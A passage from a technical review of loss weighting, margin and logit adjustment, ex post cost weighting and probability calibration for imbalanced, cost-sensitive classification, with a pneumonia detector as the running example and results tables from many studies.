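The cube root in the two-patient example also explains why Wang and colleagues' main theorem uses larger weights than usual. If a training set has R common examples for every rare one, the usual correction gives each rare example a weight of R, but the theorem uses a weight of about R³.

The theorem concerns data with far more dimensions than examples, where any two examples are nearly at right angles. Each example then adds a separate piece to the parameter vector, whose size is proportional to the example's margin. With a tail of 1/m, a weight of w multiplies the margin by w^(1/3). The common class has R times as many examples as the rare class, so for the two classes to have equal influence, each rare example must contribute R times as much as a common one, which requires w^(1/3) = R. In the maximum-margin classifier, all the margins are about equal, so the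 common class dominates and the classifier learns little about the rare one.

In the theorem, the centres of the two classes lie at right angles to each other, both at a distance μ from the origin, and random noise in d dimensions scatters the examples around them. The test data contain equal numbers of both classes. If the weight is between R³/2 and 2R³, the polynomial loss has, with high probability, a test error of at most

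exp(−c(n/R)μ⁴/d),

where n is the number of training examples and c is a constant. The maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 once R exceeds a constant times μ²√(n/d).

Wang and colleagues give a case in which both results apply, with n = d^0.2, R = d^0.15 and μ² = d^0.525. As d grows, the error of the polynomial loss tends to zero while the maximum-margin error stays at 1/8 or more. At d = 10¹⁰, the training set has only 100 examples, about three of them rare, so the theorem covers models that are very large relative to their data. In a simulation with 100 examples and a million dimensions, a weight of R³ gave the lowest error at every imbalance they tried. When R was about 10, that weight also made the error rates of the two classes nearly equal.

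### Tests on photographs

Wang and colleagues then trained networks until they had memorised two sets of photographs. The first contained CIFAR-10 cats and dogs in a ratio of 10 to 1, and for this set they used Byrd and Lipton's convolutional network. The second was 2% of CelebA, with groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images. The test sets contained equal numbers from each class or group.

The weights were inverse frequencies. In some runs they raised these weights to a power, 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for CelebA, which were the highest powers that kept training stable. The table gives the average test accuracy over ten runs with α = 1:

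| | Cross-entropy | Polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no weights | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, weights | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-10, weights to the power 1.5 | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| CelebA, no weights | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| CelebA, weights | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| CelebA, weights to the power 2 | 78.7% | 82.7% |

Weights helped only with the polynomial tail. Without weights, the polynomial loss did worse than cross-entropy, so the tail alone was no advantage.

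After tuning α and the power, they reached 67.3% on CIFAR-10. This beat weighted cross-entropy by more than nine points, the largest gain they report, but beat unweighted cross-entropy by only 6.8. The best settings were α = 2 and a power of 3, the highest power they tried. The argument for cubing the weights when α = 1 implies raising them to the fourth power when α = 2, so a wider search might have found a better setting.

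Simpler methods did as well or better on CelebA. The tuned polynomial loss raised worst-group accuracy from 43.1% to 53.3%. Deleting images until the groups were equal in size raised it to 72.1%, though with a standard error of 8.6 points. Weighted cross-entropy with early stopping had an average accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 82.7% for the best polynomial result in the table.

### Larger margins for rare classes

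Other researchers kept cross-entropy and changed the scores inside it. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019), Cao, Wei and colleagues worked out how much larger the margin of a rare class should be. They started from an upper bound on a class's error rate that is roughly proportional to 1/(γ√n), where n is the number of training examples in the class and γ is the smallest margin among them.

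With two classes, shifting the boundary without turning it increases one class's margin and reduces the other's by the same amount. The sum of the two bounds,

1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂),

is then smallest when each margin is proportional to 1/n^(1/4). With 5,000 cats and 50 dogs, the dogs' margin should be 100^(1/4) = 3.2 times the cats' margin, which leaves 76% of the gap between the classes on the dogs' side.

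If z(k) is the network's score for class k and y is the true class, their loss is

−log [ e^(z(y) − Δ(y)) / (e^(z(y) − Δ(y)) + Σ e^(z(k))) ], summed over k ≠ y,

with Δ(y) = C/n(y)^(1/4) and a tuned constant C. Subtracting Δ(y) during training means that the correct score must lead by more when the class is rare.

To make C easier to tune, Cao and colleagues rescale both the inputs to the last layer and its parameter vectors to length 1. This also stops the scores from growing without limit and making a fixed margin negligible. But a flexible enough two-class network could still give every training example the best possible score, and changing the margins would then no longer trade off one class against the other.

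### Delayed weighting

Cao and colleagues also proposed delaying the example weights. The network trains on an unweighted loss until late in the run (epoch 160 in their CIFAR-10 experiments), when the step size drops. Inverse-frequency weights then apply for the rest of training. The small steps keep the network's parameters close to their earlier values, so the second stage mainly adjusts the decision boundary.

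Cao and colleagues delayed the weighting because weighting from the start produced worse features, the internal measurements that the last layer uses. They tested the features by training new linear classifiers on them with a large balanced dataset. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that early weighting helps a network learn rare classes sooner. The two findings are compatible, because a network can separate its rare training examples quickly with features that work poorly on new ones. Cao and colleagues say they can't fully explain why delaying the weighting works.

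In one test they removed 90% of the negative film reviews from a training set and measured the error rate on each class:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.9% | 70.8% |
| Weights throughout | 5.2% | 42.1% |
| Margins and delayed weights | 4.9% | 30.8% |

The last method made fewer errors than constant weighting on both classes, so it would have a lower total cost at any cost ratio. However, it's far from the best policy when costs are very unequal. If misclassifying a negative review costs 99 and misclassifying a positive one costs 1, its expected cost for one review of each kind is 0.308 × 99 + 0.049 = 30.5, whereas labelling every review negative would cost 1.

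The margins and the delayed weights each reduced errors on their own. On iNaturalist 2018, a collection of 437,513 photographs of 8,142 species, the error rate was 42.9% with ordinary training, 36.3% with delayed weights alone, 35.4% with the margins alone and 32.0% with both.

### Additive adjustment

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, pointed out that the 1/n^(1/4) margins don't lead to the lowest balanced error, the average of the error rates of all classes, even with unlimited data. They derived an adjustment that does. If π(y) is the frequency of class y, making all classes equally common divides the probability of each class by π(y), apart from a common factor. In terms of scores, this subtracts log π(y). Their loss builds the correction into training:

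−log [ e^(z(y) + τ log π(y)) / Σₖ e^(z(k) + τ log π(k)) ].

With τ = 1, training fits the adjusted scores z + log π to the real probabilities, and the classifier then predicts from z alone. In practice, people tune τ.

Menon and colleagues proved that this loss belongs to a larger family. Each loss in the family uses a positive number δ(y) for each class. It multiplies the loss on class y by δ(y)/π(y) and adds log δ(k) to every score z(k) during training. With unlimited data, any choice of the δ(y) leads to the lowest balanced error. Setting all the δ(y) to 1 gives ordinary inverse-frequency weights, and setting δ(y) = π(y) gives the purely additive loss.

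Weights and additive terms can still behave differently during training. A weight of 99 can make a step 99 times as large, which causes the instability that An and colleagues described. An additive term cannot have this effect, because the slope of unweighted cross-entropy with respect to a score never exceeds 1.

Additive terms have little effect on separable data, the same weakness that Menon and colleagues criticise in ordinary weights. Under an exponential tail, a weight of 99 only shifts the margin by ln 99. With two classes, adding ln 99 to the exponent therefore acts like a weight of 99 once the margins are large, and the effects of both on the boundary fade at the same rate.

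This fading can take longer than a real training run. In Wang and colleagues' test on cats and dogs, additive adjustment reached 66.9%, almost the same as the tuned polynomial loss, even though the network had memorised its training data. The best τ was 3, which corresponds to a weight of 10³ = 1,000 when there are ten cats for every dog.

### Multiplicative adjustment

Multiplying the scores has a lasting effect. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combined all three kinds of adjustment in what they call the vector-scaling loss. For two classes it is

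w(y) · log(1 + e^(ι(y) − s(y)m)),

where w(y) is a weight, ι(y) an additive term and s(y) a positive factor that multiplies the margin. With more classes, it replaces each score z(k) in cross-entropy with s(k)z(k) + ι(k).

They proved that for a linear model on separable data, the best classifier approaches a cost-sensitive support vector machine as the allowed length of the parameter vector grows. This older method requires a different minimum margin for each class. In the limit, the required margins are inversely proportional to the factors, and w and ι have no effect on the classifier.

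Because the loss has an exponential tail, training continues to favour whichever class has the larger loss, so the exponents s(y)m must grow together. If the factor is 1/4.6 for pneumonia and 1 for healthy patients, the pneumonia margin must become 4.6 times as large. A weight or an additive term, by contrast, only shifts an exponent by a constant.

A small factor initially hurts the class it is meant to help. When all scores are zero, a factor of 1/4.6 has the same effect on the first step as a weight of 1/4.6, so pneumonia examples have too little influence at the start of training. Kini and colleagues therefore use additive terms to offset the factors early on.

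Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, give a precise rule for this, ι = −2 log s. For the two patients, this means adding 2 ln 4.6 = 3.1 to the pneumonia exponent. Under exponential loss, the two margins are then ln(1 + 2t)/s and ln(1 + 2t), which are in the right ratio from the start. The table shows the boundary over time for four losses. The first two use a weight of 99, and the last two use a factor of 1/4.6 instead:

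| Time t | Exponential, weight | Polynomial tail, weight | Exponential, factor | Exponential, factor and additive term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.66 | −0.67 | +0.45 | −0.64 |
| 100 | −0.30 | −0.64 | −0.34 | −0.64 |
| 10⁶ | −0.14 | −0.64 | −0.57 | −0.64 |
| Limit | 0 | −0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 |

Behnia and colleagues also extended the theory to spurious correlations, such as the link between waterbirds and watery backgrounds. In a linear model with many more dimensions than examples, they proved that the worst-group error tends to zero however unequal the groups are, provided that the true feature is at least as strong as the spurious one and certain other conditions hold. With additive terms alone, the error doesn't tend to zero when the groups are unequal and the spurious feature is strong enough. Behnia and colleagues use factors proportional to group size, which make the margins of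 rare examples R times as large as those of common ones. Cubed weights with a polynomial tail produce the same ratio.

The experiments match the theory less closely. Kini and colleagues trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the classes had 100 times fewer images than the others. Accuracy on balanced data was 62.7% with ordinary training, 67.3% with weights, 73.3% with factors, 78.2% with additive terms and 79.1% with both factors and additive terms. They tuned the settings on the same images they used to report accuracy, which probably makes the tuned results slightly too high.

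Additive terms did better than factors on all four image datasets, although the theorem implies that only the factors have a lasting effect. The networks may not have trained for long enough to approach the limit. In one run with factors alone, training accuracy was only about 93% after 200 epochs. Additive terms raised it to about 97% and also improved test accuracy. By 300 epochs both networks were closer to fitting all the data, and their test accuracies were nearly equal, as the theory predicts.

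On Waterbirds, where training lasted 300 epochs, factors helped more than additive terms. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with ordinary training, 70.1% with additive terms, 75.4% with factors and 76.7% with both. Combining factors with group DRO raised it to 79.9%. But Idrissi and colleagues had reached 85.5% by tuning ordinary training, so a special loss may not be the most effective way to improve a network.

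### Adjustments on data that overlap

A loss designed for memorising networks can give the wrong decisions when a model can't separate the data. Scott's check finds the level of risk at which the pulls on a score of zero cancel. With a factor of 1/4.6 on pneumonia and no other adjustment, they cancel at

1 / (1 + 1/4.6) = 0.82.

With enough data, the detector would therefore raise the alarm only for patients with a risk above 82%, although the costs imply a threshold of 1%. Adding a weight of 99 × 4.6 = 458 on pneumonia would restore the 1% threshold. On separable data this weight would not change the limit, so a hospital could in principle use the factor to set the margins and the weight to set the threshold.

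The polynomial loss gives the correct 1% threshold with a weight of 99, but a weight of 99³ lowers the threshold to about one in a million. Raising the weights to a power therefore makes sense only if the model memorises its training data.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* that classes often overlap in applications such as fraud detection, where the rare class is a tiny share of the data but still contains many examples. In a simulation with 200 rare points and 500 times as many common ones, vector scaling with a constant factor produced a dividing line at the same angle as ordinary cross-entropy. A loss that put more emphasis on badly classified examples changed the angle and ranked the examples better.

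### Weights that equalise class losses

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, recalculate the weights throughout training to make the weighted losses of the classes as equal as possible. The method is based on their proof that every class has the same average loss under neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of networks on balanced data. In this pattern, the feature vectors of each class converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes become evenly spaced, like the corners of an equilateral triangle when there are three classes.

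Let L(y) be the current average loss of class y, and let L̄ be the mean of these averages over the classes. For each batch, the method chooses the weight that minimises

(w(y)L(y) − L̄)² + α(w(y) − w₀(y))²,

where w₀(y) is a starting weight, usually 1, and α now sets how strongly the method favours it. The solution is

w(y) = (L̄L(y) + αw₀(y)) / (L(y)² + α).

A second factor gives more weight to classes that have appeared in fewer batches.

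The formula equalises the weighted losses, not the losses themselves. If two classes have losses of 0.2 and 1.0 and α is zero, their weights are 3 and 0.6, so the class with the higher loss gets less weight, whereas Group DRO would give it more. With α at zero, the method in effect minimises the sum of the logarithms of the class losses. The logarithm cancels the exponential tail, so a class keeps influencing the parameters even when its loss is tiny. But if α is above zero, the weights return to w₀ as the losses approach zero, and the usual argument that their effect fades applies again.

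The method raised balanced accuracy from 41.6% to 47.9% on a 100-class dataset, a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. Fixed inverse-frequency weights lowered it to 38.2%. The recalculated weights alone reached 46.7%, and the correction for batch frequency alone reached 45.4%. Each figure is an average of three runs. On ImageNet-LT, a larger dataset, the method raised overall accuracy from 44.1% to 46.4%, but accuracy on the rarest classes was still only 8.3%.

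### Using error costs instead of class frequencies

All these methods set their adjustments from class frequencies, but a hospital would need to set them from costs. The table shows how costs could enter each formula if the training data have the same mix of classes as the patients in use. Here c(y) is the cost of misclassifying class y:

| Method | Quantity to set | From frequencies | From costs |
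|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial tail | Weight | Power of 1/n(y) | Power of c(y) |
| Larger margins | Δ(y) | 1/n(y)^(1/4) | √c(y) · n(y)^(1/4) |
| Additive adjustment | Term added in training | log π(y) | −log c(y) |
| Multiplicative adjustment | Factor s(y) | Power of n(y) | Power of 1/c(y) |
| Equal class losses | Target for the weighted loss | L̄ | c(y)L̄ |

The additive version follows from the decision rule. When each class has a single cost, the best prediction is the class with the highest c(y) times its probability, which is equivalent to adding log c(y) to each class's score. If −log c(y) is added to the scores during training, the network learns scores that already include the log c(y) term. Menon and colleagues mention that their method extends to unequal error costs but leave a detailed study to future work. The margin formula in the table comes from multiplying each class's error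 bound by its cost and frequency.

The last row could have an extreme effect. With exponential loss and α at zero, the two patients' margins would grow in a ratio of 99 to 1, which would put the boundary at −0.98, very close to the healthy patient.

For the polynomial and multiplicative methods, the costs alone do not determine the right power. Suppose that sick and healthy patients are equally common, and that new patients follow bell curves centred on 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of σ. The boundary with the lowest expected cost is then at −σ²(ln 99)/2. If σ is 0.53, the boundary is at −0.64 and the margins should be in a ratio of 4.6, but if σ is 0.3, it is at −0.21 and the ratio should be 1.5. A training set with one patient in each class contains no information about σ, so the hospital would have to tune the power on validation data, just as it would tune a penalty.

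Even with more than two classes, each formula in the table has only one cost per class. Menon and colleagues describe a more general loss with a separate margin for every pair of classes, which could in principle represent a full cost matrix. Their theorem covers only pairwise margins derived from one number per class.

The experiments on these losses mostly measured balanced or worst-group accuracy. Cao and colleagues came closest to testing unequal costs when they tried a version of their method for test data with known but unequal class frequencies, since a class's frequency and its cost both multiply its error rate in the total cost. A direct test would give each method the same cost matrix, tune it for the lowest total cost on validation data, and compare it on new patients with a well-tuned penalty.

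## Training without costs and applying them afterwards

Penalties, early stopping and special loss functions are all meant to keep costs effective during training. A hospital can instead leave the costs out of training and apply them to the finished model's probabilities, as Elkan recommended in 2001. Autor and colleagues call this ex post weighting. The pneumonia detector would then raise the alarm at a predicted probability of 1% instead of 50%.

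### Comparisons from 2006 to 2022

Zhou and Liu (2006), in *Training Cost-Sensitive Neural Networks with Methods Addressing the Class Imbalance Problem*, compared the two approaches on small networks with ten hidden units. They used 12 two-class datasets and nine with more classes. To bring costs into training, they copied examples of expensive classes or deleted examples of cheap ones. To apply costs afterwards, they multiplied the outputs of an ordinary network by the class costs. The costs were random whole numbers from 1 to 10. The table gives the average cost of errors relative to ordinary training, so a figure below 1 is an improvement:

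| | Copying | Deleting | Costs applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| More classes, one cost per true class | 1.01 | 2.06 | 0.89 |
| More classes, a separate cost for each mistake | 1.17 | 2.41 | 0.97 |

On the two-class datasets, applying costs afterwards reduced high-cost errors by 46% on average and raised total errors by 20%. Copying reduced high-cost errors by only 31% and raised total errors by 38%. The difference was largest on two thyroid datasets, where one class outnumbered the other by about 10 to 1 and 20 to 1. Copying raised costs on these datasets by 28% and 60%, while applying costs afterwards lowered them by 17% on both.

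The benefit almost vanished when each kind of mistake had its own cost. Zhou and Liu had added up the costs for each true class, an old shortcut from work on decision trees, so their adjustment ignored part of the cost matrix. Calculating the expected cost of each possible answer would have used the whole matrix.

*Instance weighting versus threshold adjusting for cost-sensitive classification* (Zhao, 2007) examined whether weights change what a model learns or only move its threshold. It used ROC curves, which plot the share of positives a model detects against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. If weighting leaves the curve unchanged, moving the threshold can produce the same trade-offs.

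Zhao trained six kinds of model on 13 two-class datasets with cost ratios of 1:5, 1:1 and 5:1. Changing the ratio barely altered the curves for naive Bayes and only slightly altered those for logistic regression and neural networks. Decision trees, rule learners and decision tables produced a very different curve at each ratio, and no curve was best everywhere. Zhao therefore recommends weighting for these symbolic models and adjusting the threshold for the others. The trees used the software's default settings, so they were not the unpruned, smoothed trees for which Elkan recommended adjusting the threshold.

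The broadest comparison comes from Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* They used nine datasets on fraud, marketing, customer loss and credit, in which each case had its own costs. They measured savings, which are 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model no better than giving every case the cheaper of the two labels. The table shows average savings with a threshold of 0.5, with a threshold calculated from each case's costs, and with that threshold after recalibration on validation data:

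| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold from costs | Threshold from costs, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no weights | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression, weights | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Neural network, no weights | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Neural network, weights | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Boosted trees, no weights | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Boosted trees, weights | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

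An unweighted model saved very little until the threshold included the costs. A weighted model's training already included them, so applying the cost-based threshold to it counted them twice. When each network used the right threshold for its outputs, the two approaches were almost equal, at 0.41 and 0.40. Boosted trees did better without weights.

### X-rays and photographs with one class weighted 99 to 1

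Autor and colleagues make a stronger claim: weighted training can do worse than training without weights and applying them afterwards, even on the weighted loss that weighted training minimises. They trained an image network for 40 epochs on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with either a single disease or "no finding". In each of four tests, they gave a different condition 99 times the weight of every other class. A fifth test used inverse-frequency weights. They also fine-tuned a pretrained image model with 86 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, giving the extra weight to the hardest class in each dataset (cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100).

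They repeated every test five times with each method. To compare the networks on the same scale, they multiplied the unweighted network's class probabilities by the weights and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then calculated the weighted loss of both networks on test data. They also measured classification utility, the average weight earned by correct answers, for which higher is better:

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
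|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (hazy lung tissue) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| X-rays, inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10 cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-100 maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

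Ex post weighting had a lower average loss than weighted training in every test. In all but the infiltration test, its worst run had a lower loss than weighted training's best run.

The gains in utility were smaller. Utility rose by 5.8% for pneumonia but didn't change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. On the cat photographs, the loss fell by 27% while utility rose by only 0.1%, because both networks already classified almost everything correctly. Utility is the more relevant measure for a hospital, since a better probability helps a patient only if it changes a decision. Autor and colleagues add that three of them had earlier found economically small effects when a detector only had to classify patients as having pneumonia or not.

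### Whether weights discourage learning

Autor and colleagues explain the gap by treating the loss as an incentive scheme. The loss determines both the best output for a given risk and how much a model is rewarded for learning to tell patients apart. Weights of 99 and 1 push most outputs towards pneumonia. A patient with a 25% risk gets an output of 0.97, and a patient with a 75% risk gets 0.997. Learning to tell two such patients apart therefore lowers the weighted loss very little.

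The effect depends on the level of risk. Suppose a model gives everyone in a group the same probability, then learns to split the group into two halves with different risks. The table shows how much this lowers the average loss and the average cost of the best decisions. The weights have the same scaling as in the experiments, so a model that gives every patient the average risk, here 1%, has the same loss with and without them.

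| What the model learns | Fall in loss, no weights | Fall in loss, weights | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| To divide a 50% risk into 25% and 75% | 0.131 | 0.0033 | 0 |
| To divide a 1% risk into 0.5% and 1.5% | 0.0013 | 0.0008 | 0.25 |

Weighting makes the reward for the coarse distinction about 40 times smaller, but a hospital that raises the alarm at 1% has no use for that distinction. The reward for the fine distinction, which does change decisions, shrinks by only about a third. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights can even strengthen the reward at extreme probabilities. Their account may therefore need a further step to explain the whole gap. Perhaps a network discovers features that separate low-risk patients while it is learning to separate the obvious cases, so a weaker signal from the obvious cases slows all its learning. That is plausible, but the experiments don't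 test it separately.

Autor and colleagues reject the simpler explanation that the weighted network does worse only because weighted estimates vary more than unweighted ones. They argue that if noise were the only cause, an unweighted network should win even without the ex post correction, but the uncorrected network did worse than the weighted one.

This argument doesn't rule out noise, because the two networks estimate different quantities until the correction puts them on the same scale. Without the correction, even a model that output every patient's exact risk would lose the comparison. For a patient with a true pneumonia risk of 1%, with weights of 99 and 1, an output of 1% has an expected loss of 4.57, compared with 1.37 for the best output, 0.5.

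The noise could be considerable. About 0.3% of the training X-rays show pneumonia, so roughly 200 images have the large weight. By the effective-sample-size formula, the 64,000 training images are equivalent to about 3,500 equally weighted ones, or about 5%. The share is similar for cardiomegaly and pneumothorax but 12% for infiltration, which is much more common and also showed the smallest gain from ex post weighting. This fits the noise explanation, though four conditions are too few to establish it. Repeating the comparison with training sets of different sizes would be a better test, because noise should shrink as the data grow.

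Late memorisation does not obviously explain the pneumonia result, because both methods reached their lowest weighted loss within the first ten epochs, whereas Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of weights fade over hundreds. But a large network could still have overfitted 200 heavily weighted images in ten epochs, much as LaBonte and colleagues suspected happens with rare groups. Memorisation is harder to rule out on CIFAR, because the model was very large for 50,000 training images and Autor and colleagues report only test results.

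They also used the test data to pick the best epoch in each run, which makes all the figures slightly too good. This can't explain the difference in pneumonia loss, because ex post weighting was ahead at every epoch of every run. It matters more for utility, which fluctuates during training because the test set has fewer than 70 X-rays with pneumonia and each counts as much as 99 others. The best utility over 40 epochs is therefore partly luck.

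Another problem is that the loss rises both when a model can't tell patients apart and when its probabilities are badly calibrated. To compare what the networks had learned, Autor and colleagues would have needed to recalibrate both on held-out data first. They didn't, so some of the gap may be due to poor calibration that a hospital could easily correct.

They argue more broadly that specifying the right objective is not enough to align AI systems with human objectives, because a model can learn less from training on that objective than from training on another. The experiments support a modest version of this claim. The weighted loss represented the assumed costs correctly, and a network that fully minimised it would have made the lowest-cost decisions. But training on the weighted loss didn't minimise it as well as training without costs and applying them afterwards, although in two of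 the X-ray tests the decisions were no worse. Their theory covers classification with standard losses, so they can only conjecture that the problem grows in more complex systems.

### Where weighting has an advantage

Weighting helps most when a model is too simple to represent the true probabilities, as Dmochowski and colleagues showed with linear classifiers. In the comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, logistic regression was the only model that gained from using costs during training once the threshold was set correctly. Its savings rose from 0.36 to 0.37 with weights, and to 0.38 when training minimised the expected cost directly.

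Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, reports a much larger effect. The task was to predict whether a simulated robot would fail within about five seconds. Straying from the path had a cost of 1, and coming too close to an obstacle, a near miss, had a cost of 5. Ferzana weighted each failure by one plus twice its cost, so the weights were 3 for a deviation, 11 for a near miss and 1 for normal operation. A second, adaptive version also raised the weight when the robot was moving fast, was near an obstacle or had unreliable sensor readings. The results for logistic regression were:

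| | Near misses detected | False-alarm rate | Cost of missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes | 85.1% | 14.3% | 1,940 |
| Adjusted threshold | 91.8% | 23.7% | 1,044 |
| Fixed cost weights | 98.5% | 33.3% | 313 |
| Adaptive cost weights | 99.8% | 49.9% | 82 |

More flexible models had little room to improve, since without cost weights a neural network already detected 99.1% of near misses and boosted trees 99.8%. Ferzana also tried data from a real wall-following robot, with sharp turns in place of near misses. Weights raised logistic regression's detection rate from 67.9% to 100%, but copying high-cost examples made no difference to a neural network.

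The methods in the table can't be compared directly, because a model that raises more false alarms will also catch more failures. When Ferzana set the two weighted models to the same false-alarm rate, the advantage of adaptive weights shrank from 1.3 percentage points to 0.2. Ferzana didn't run this test on the adjusted threshold, so lowering it further might have matched the results of the fixed weights.

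False alarms also had no cost in these results. Each test group had about 6,000 normal samples, so the fixed weights produced about 580 more false alarms than the adjusted threshold, while reducing the cost of missed failures by 731. The fixed weights therefore lower the total cost only if a false alarm costs less than about 1.3 path deviations. The full simulation contained nine times as many normal samples as the test data, and at those proportions a false alarm would have to cost less than about 0.14 path deviations.

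Weights may still have an advantage here, because the failures have different costs. A threshold on the probability of any failure treats a likely near miss and a likely deviation alike, whereas weights can turn the boundary towards near misses. A fairer method of applying costs after training would predict the probability of each type of failure separately, multiply each probability by its cost and add up the results.

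Kang and Mussmann found no such advantage in their 2026 tests of instance-level costs. Besides online comments and blood pressure, they used photographs of turkeys that might be injured and of plants that might be wild or cultivated. The table gives the cost of errors as a percentage of the highest possible cost:

| | Ordinary training | Weights | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1.76% | 1.79% | 1.77% |
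| Blood pressure | 14.83% | 14.46% | 15.29% |
| Turkeys | 4.16% | 3.55% | 3.67% |
| Plants | 10.39% | 11.08% | 10.38% |
| Artificial data | 0.50% | 0.40% | 0.56% |

On the real data, the adjusted threshold did not help any more consistently than the weights. Both seemed to help with the turkeys, but the confidence intervals overlap with those for ordinary training. For plants, weights made the results worse when Kang and Mussmann kept the image network fixed, but improved them from 9.34% to 8.77% when they fine-tuned the whole network. The costs in their data depended mainly on how clear an example was, so a new threshold had less to correct than in a problem where one kind of mistake costs 99 times as much as the other.

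### Calibration at a threshold of 1%

Applying costs after training works only if the predicted probabilities are accurate. In the study by Vanderschueren and colleagues, the unweighted models were well calibrated before any correction. Their average Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.07 both before and after recalibration. The study's neural networks had a single hidden layer, and larger networks that memorise their data often give much less reliable probabilities.

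In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) tracked this change while training an image network on 10,000 pictures of cars and trucks. They measured its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Early in training, this error was below 0.05 on both training and test images, even though the network misclassified more than 20% of the test images. As the network memorised its training set, its calibration error fell towards zero on the training images, but on the test images it rose towards the proportion misclassified.

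A memorising network is expected to end up this way. If it gives every image a probability of 0 or 1, it is completely confident, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy equals its error rate. A network that received new images in every epoch stayed well calibrated on test images.

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) describes the same problem with newer training methods. With one of them, Muon, calibration error fell almost to zero on the training data but stayed high on the test data. A hospital therefore needs data from patients outside the training set to check or correct a memorising network's probabilities.

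Overconfidence matters far more at a threshold of 1% than at 50%. Suppose a detector ranks patients correctly, but all its scores, the logarithms of the odds, are too large by the same factor. At a threshold of 50% its decisions don't change, because a score of zero stays at zero. At a threshold of 1%, the detector raises the alarm only when the true risk is well above 1%:

| Factor by which scores are too large | True risk needed for an alarm |
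|---|---|
| 1 (calibrated) | 1.0% |
| 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 9.1% |

With a factor of 1.5, a patient with a 4% risk gets a probability of 0.8%, an error of only about three percentage points. But the detector then raises no alarm, at an expected cost of 3.96, when the expected cost of an alarm is 0.96. Average calibration error can hide this problem. If one patient in 20 has this risk and the other probabilities are exact, the calibration error is only 0.0016, but the missing alarms add 0.15 to the average cost per patient.

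Temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration, divides all the scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. It would correct this detector exactly. Isotonic regression, which Vanderschueren and colleagues used, can correct more complicated errors but needs more data. Neither method can rank a sick patient above a healthy one with a higher score, so neither can repair a ranking that memorisation has damaged.

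Checking probabilities near 1% also takes many patients. Among 1,000 held-out patients with a true risk of 1%, about ten will be sick, with a standard error of about three, so the hospital could easily measure a risk of 0.7% or 1.3%. With 10,000 such patients, the standard error falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Instead of correcting the probabilities, the hospital can choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on held-out patients, much as Elkan advised for naive Bayes. This requires a good ranking but not calibrated probabilities. In *Comparative study of cost-sensitive classifiers*, Ling and Sheng found that their version of this method almost always had the lowest cost of those they compared. For the unweighted neural networks tested by Vanderschueren and colleagues, a single threshold chosen this way saved 0.35, the same as one calculated from average costs. The hospital would have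 to choose a new threshold whenever its costs or mix of patients changed.
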